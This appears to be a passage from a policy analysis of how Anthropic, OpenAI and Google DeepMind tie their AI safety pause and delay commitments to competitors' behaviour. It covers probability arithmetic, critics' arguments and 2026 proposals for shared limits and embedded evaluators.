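One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row. The promises to delay also apply only to models far more capable than those the old policy covered. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. A model could help someone make a biological weapon long before it met either condition.

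Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other situations. Anthropic clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and by July the policy said that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This gives employees and the public some indication of the company's intentions, but any company can choose to pause, whereas the old policy could require Anthropic to do so.

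The new policy makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

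Version 3.0 also introduced nonbinding public safety goals. Anthropic grades itself on them, but missing one would not stop it from training or releasing a model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its filters for biological weapons. This supports the company's claim that achievable goals can drive progress.

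### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its requirements depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI said that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
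- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but it doesn't prevent a gradual decline in safeguards. If a competitor with no such rule keeps weakening its safeguards, OpenAI could keep weakening its own, as long as they stay slightly better. The condition about overall risk should stop this if OpenAI counts the effect of its decision on other companies as well as the effect of its own model.

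Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all relevant developers provided similar protection. Its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Google DeepMind can use this reservation even if no competitor has released anything dangerous, so it has more freedom than OpenAI has under its clause.

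OpenAI may change its clause in the rewrite it announced in August. The Free Press Journal reports that much of the framework dates from 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite to Astra's hacking abilities. But on 1 September, when OpenAI placed Astra at its highest risk level, it still linked to the April 2025 revision as its current framework. In a new version, OpenAI could usefully specify what evidence about a competitor would be enough to invoke the clause, and how soon it would restore its safeguards if the competitor improved.

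### Whether stopping alone reduces the risk

Anthropic's argument for the change is that one company's limits may not lower the total risk if others go ahead. Some simple arithmetic shows what has to be true for this to hold. If three companies have independent yearly chances p₁, p₂ and p₃ of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose the chance is 2% for each of the three companies. The total is then about 5.9%, and it falls to 4.0% if one company stops. Stopping alone therefore helps unless it raises the chance for each of the other two to about 3% or more, perhaps because they took on the first company's customers and researchers and moved faster.

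The result changes if the company that stops is much safer than the others. If its own chance is 0.5%, the other two only have to rise from 2% to about 2.25% each to cancel the benefit. This helps Anthropic's case, but the old policy requires a company to pause only when it cannot provide adequate safeguards, and it then has less reason to believe its own chance is so low.

The case for relaxing a limit because of competitors also depends on the type of harm, and it is much stronger for misuse filters than for containment. If a criminal can get the same help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, one company's misuse filter may prevent very little. But a competitor's carelessness does not make a company's own test environment safer. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's testing, and each additional company that runs such tests without adequate containment adds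 to the danger. Anthropic's conditional promises do not distinguish between misuse filters and containment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that staying in the race also lets a leading company pull others towards better practices. He gives the example of recruits who tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for its safety work. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. He considers a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

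### The case for keeping the promise

The main argument against the change is that the pledge was most useful in the situation that Anthropic now gives as a reason to drop it. A promise to stop matters most when a company cannot make its model safe and competitors are about to overtake it, because that is when its managers will most want to continue. If competition releases the company from the promise, people lose its protection when they most need it.

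Critics have attacked both the idea that competitors can justify weaker limits and the strategy behind it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, is among the critics of OpenAI's clause (Fortune, 2025). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor exchange because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, and he points out that a company can set an example from second place.

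Anthropic can reply that a promise has little value if keeping it would make the world more dangerous. That would be a good reason to break the promise once the danger was clear, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw it in advance. If Anthropic withdraws it early, competitors and governments know that Anthropic may continue too, and they have less reason to agree on a common limit.

### Stated dependence and evidence of failure

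A company can more fairly blame a failed assumption if it stated the assumption when it made the commitment. Fairness also depends on who has to produce evidence that the assumption failed, since a company often doesn't know what its competitors are doing.

| Commitment | How the text mentions competitors | What applies if nobody knows what competitors are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from October 2024 to February 2026 | As an exception in a footnote | The pledge to pause |
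| Anthropic, since February 2026 | As a condition of each promise to delay | No promise to delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | As an exception with four conditions | OpenAI's full requirements |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | As a general reservation | Whatever Google DeepMind decides |

Under Anthropic's rewrite, missing evidence therefore counts against a delay instead of in favor of one, much as a sunset clause makes a rule lapse instead of continue when nobody acts. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it often won't have enough information to know which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. If a competitor keeps its safeguards secret, it is harder to show that Anthropic has to delay.

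Anthropic's old policy stated only part of its dependence on competitors. A footnote covered the case where a competitor reached a dangerous level without protection. Anthropic also hoped that governments would help with the most difficult safeguards, but it stated this most clearly in its 2026 account, after the hope had failed. If it had recorded this hope as an assumption in 2023, and said what would show that the assumption had failed, outsiders could have checked its reasoning as events unfolded.

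The evidence that the assumption had failed is also mixed. Anthropic had good evidence that the federal government was moving slowly and that some safeguards were beyond any single company. But the main reason it gave for the change was the danger that a careful company would pause while careless ones continued, and it said that "this situation has not yet arisen". It repeated the sentence in July. Anthropic was preparing for the assumption to fail, and its existing footnote allowed it to respond to much of that failure when it came.

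The evidence therefore supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. Anthropic could have turned the safeguards that need government help into recommendations and kept its pledge to pause for everything it could do alone, with the footnote as a way out. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about seatbelts when it held that doubts about one way of meeting a requirement did not justify removing the whole requirement. Under the narrower change, Anthropic would still have faced the difficult choice that the pledge was meant to force if a model needed protection that no company could provide.

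### Whether the 2026 pledges restore the assumption

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies give embedded evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others and has since begun working with some evaluators. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed that month, recommends similar steps for the industry.

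Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections depends on strong evidence about every competitor. Evaluators embedded in each company could supply some of the missing evidence, but they would need permission to tell one company, or at least the public, what they had found at another.

An agreed limit on development is much further away. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported in October that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and warned that it would be difficult to get all the leading developers to agree. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards. Their reason, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, was that progress should not put more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage".

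The proposal would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. The levels would be defined partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, a weakness it shares with training compute.

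OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down unilaterally. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI saying that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says that Anthropic chose to delay even though no security incident had prompted it, and that it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

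These pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop unless its competitors do. However, they are short, and a company can hope to catch up after six weeks but perhaps not after two years. The pauses are also not commitments, so a competitor considering whether to slow down cannot rely on Anthropic to continue its delay in the way it might have relied on the 2023 pledge.

Amodei now says voluntary commitments are not enough. According to Diario TI, he wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and be able to block their training or release. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which gives competitors much less time to overtake it. A law that bound every American developer would restore much of what the 2023 policy assumed, although developers in other countries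 could still go ahead.
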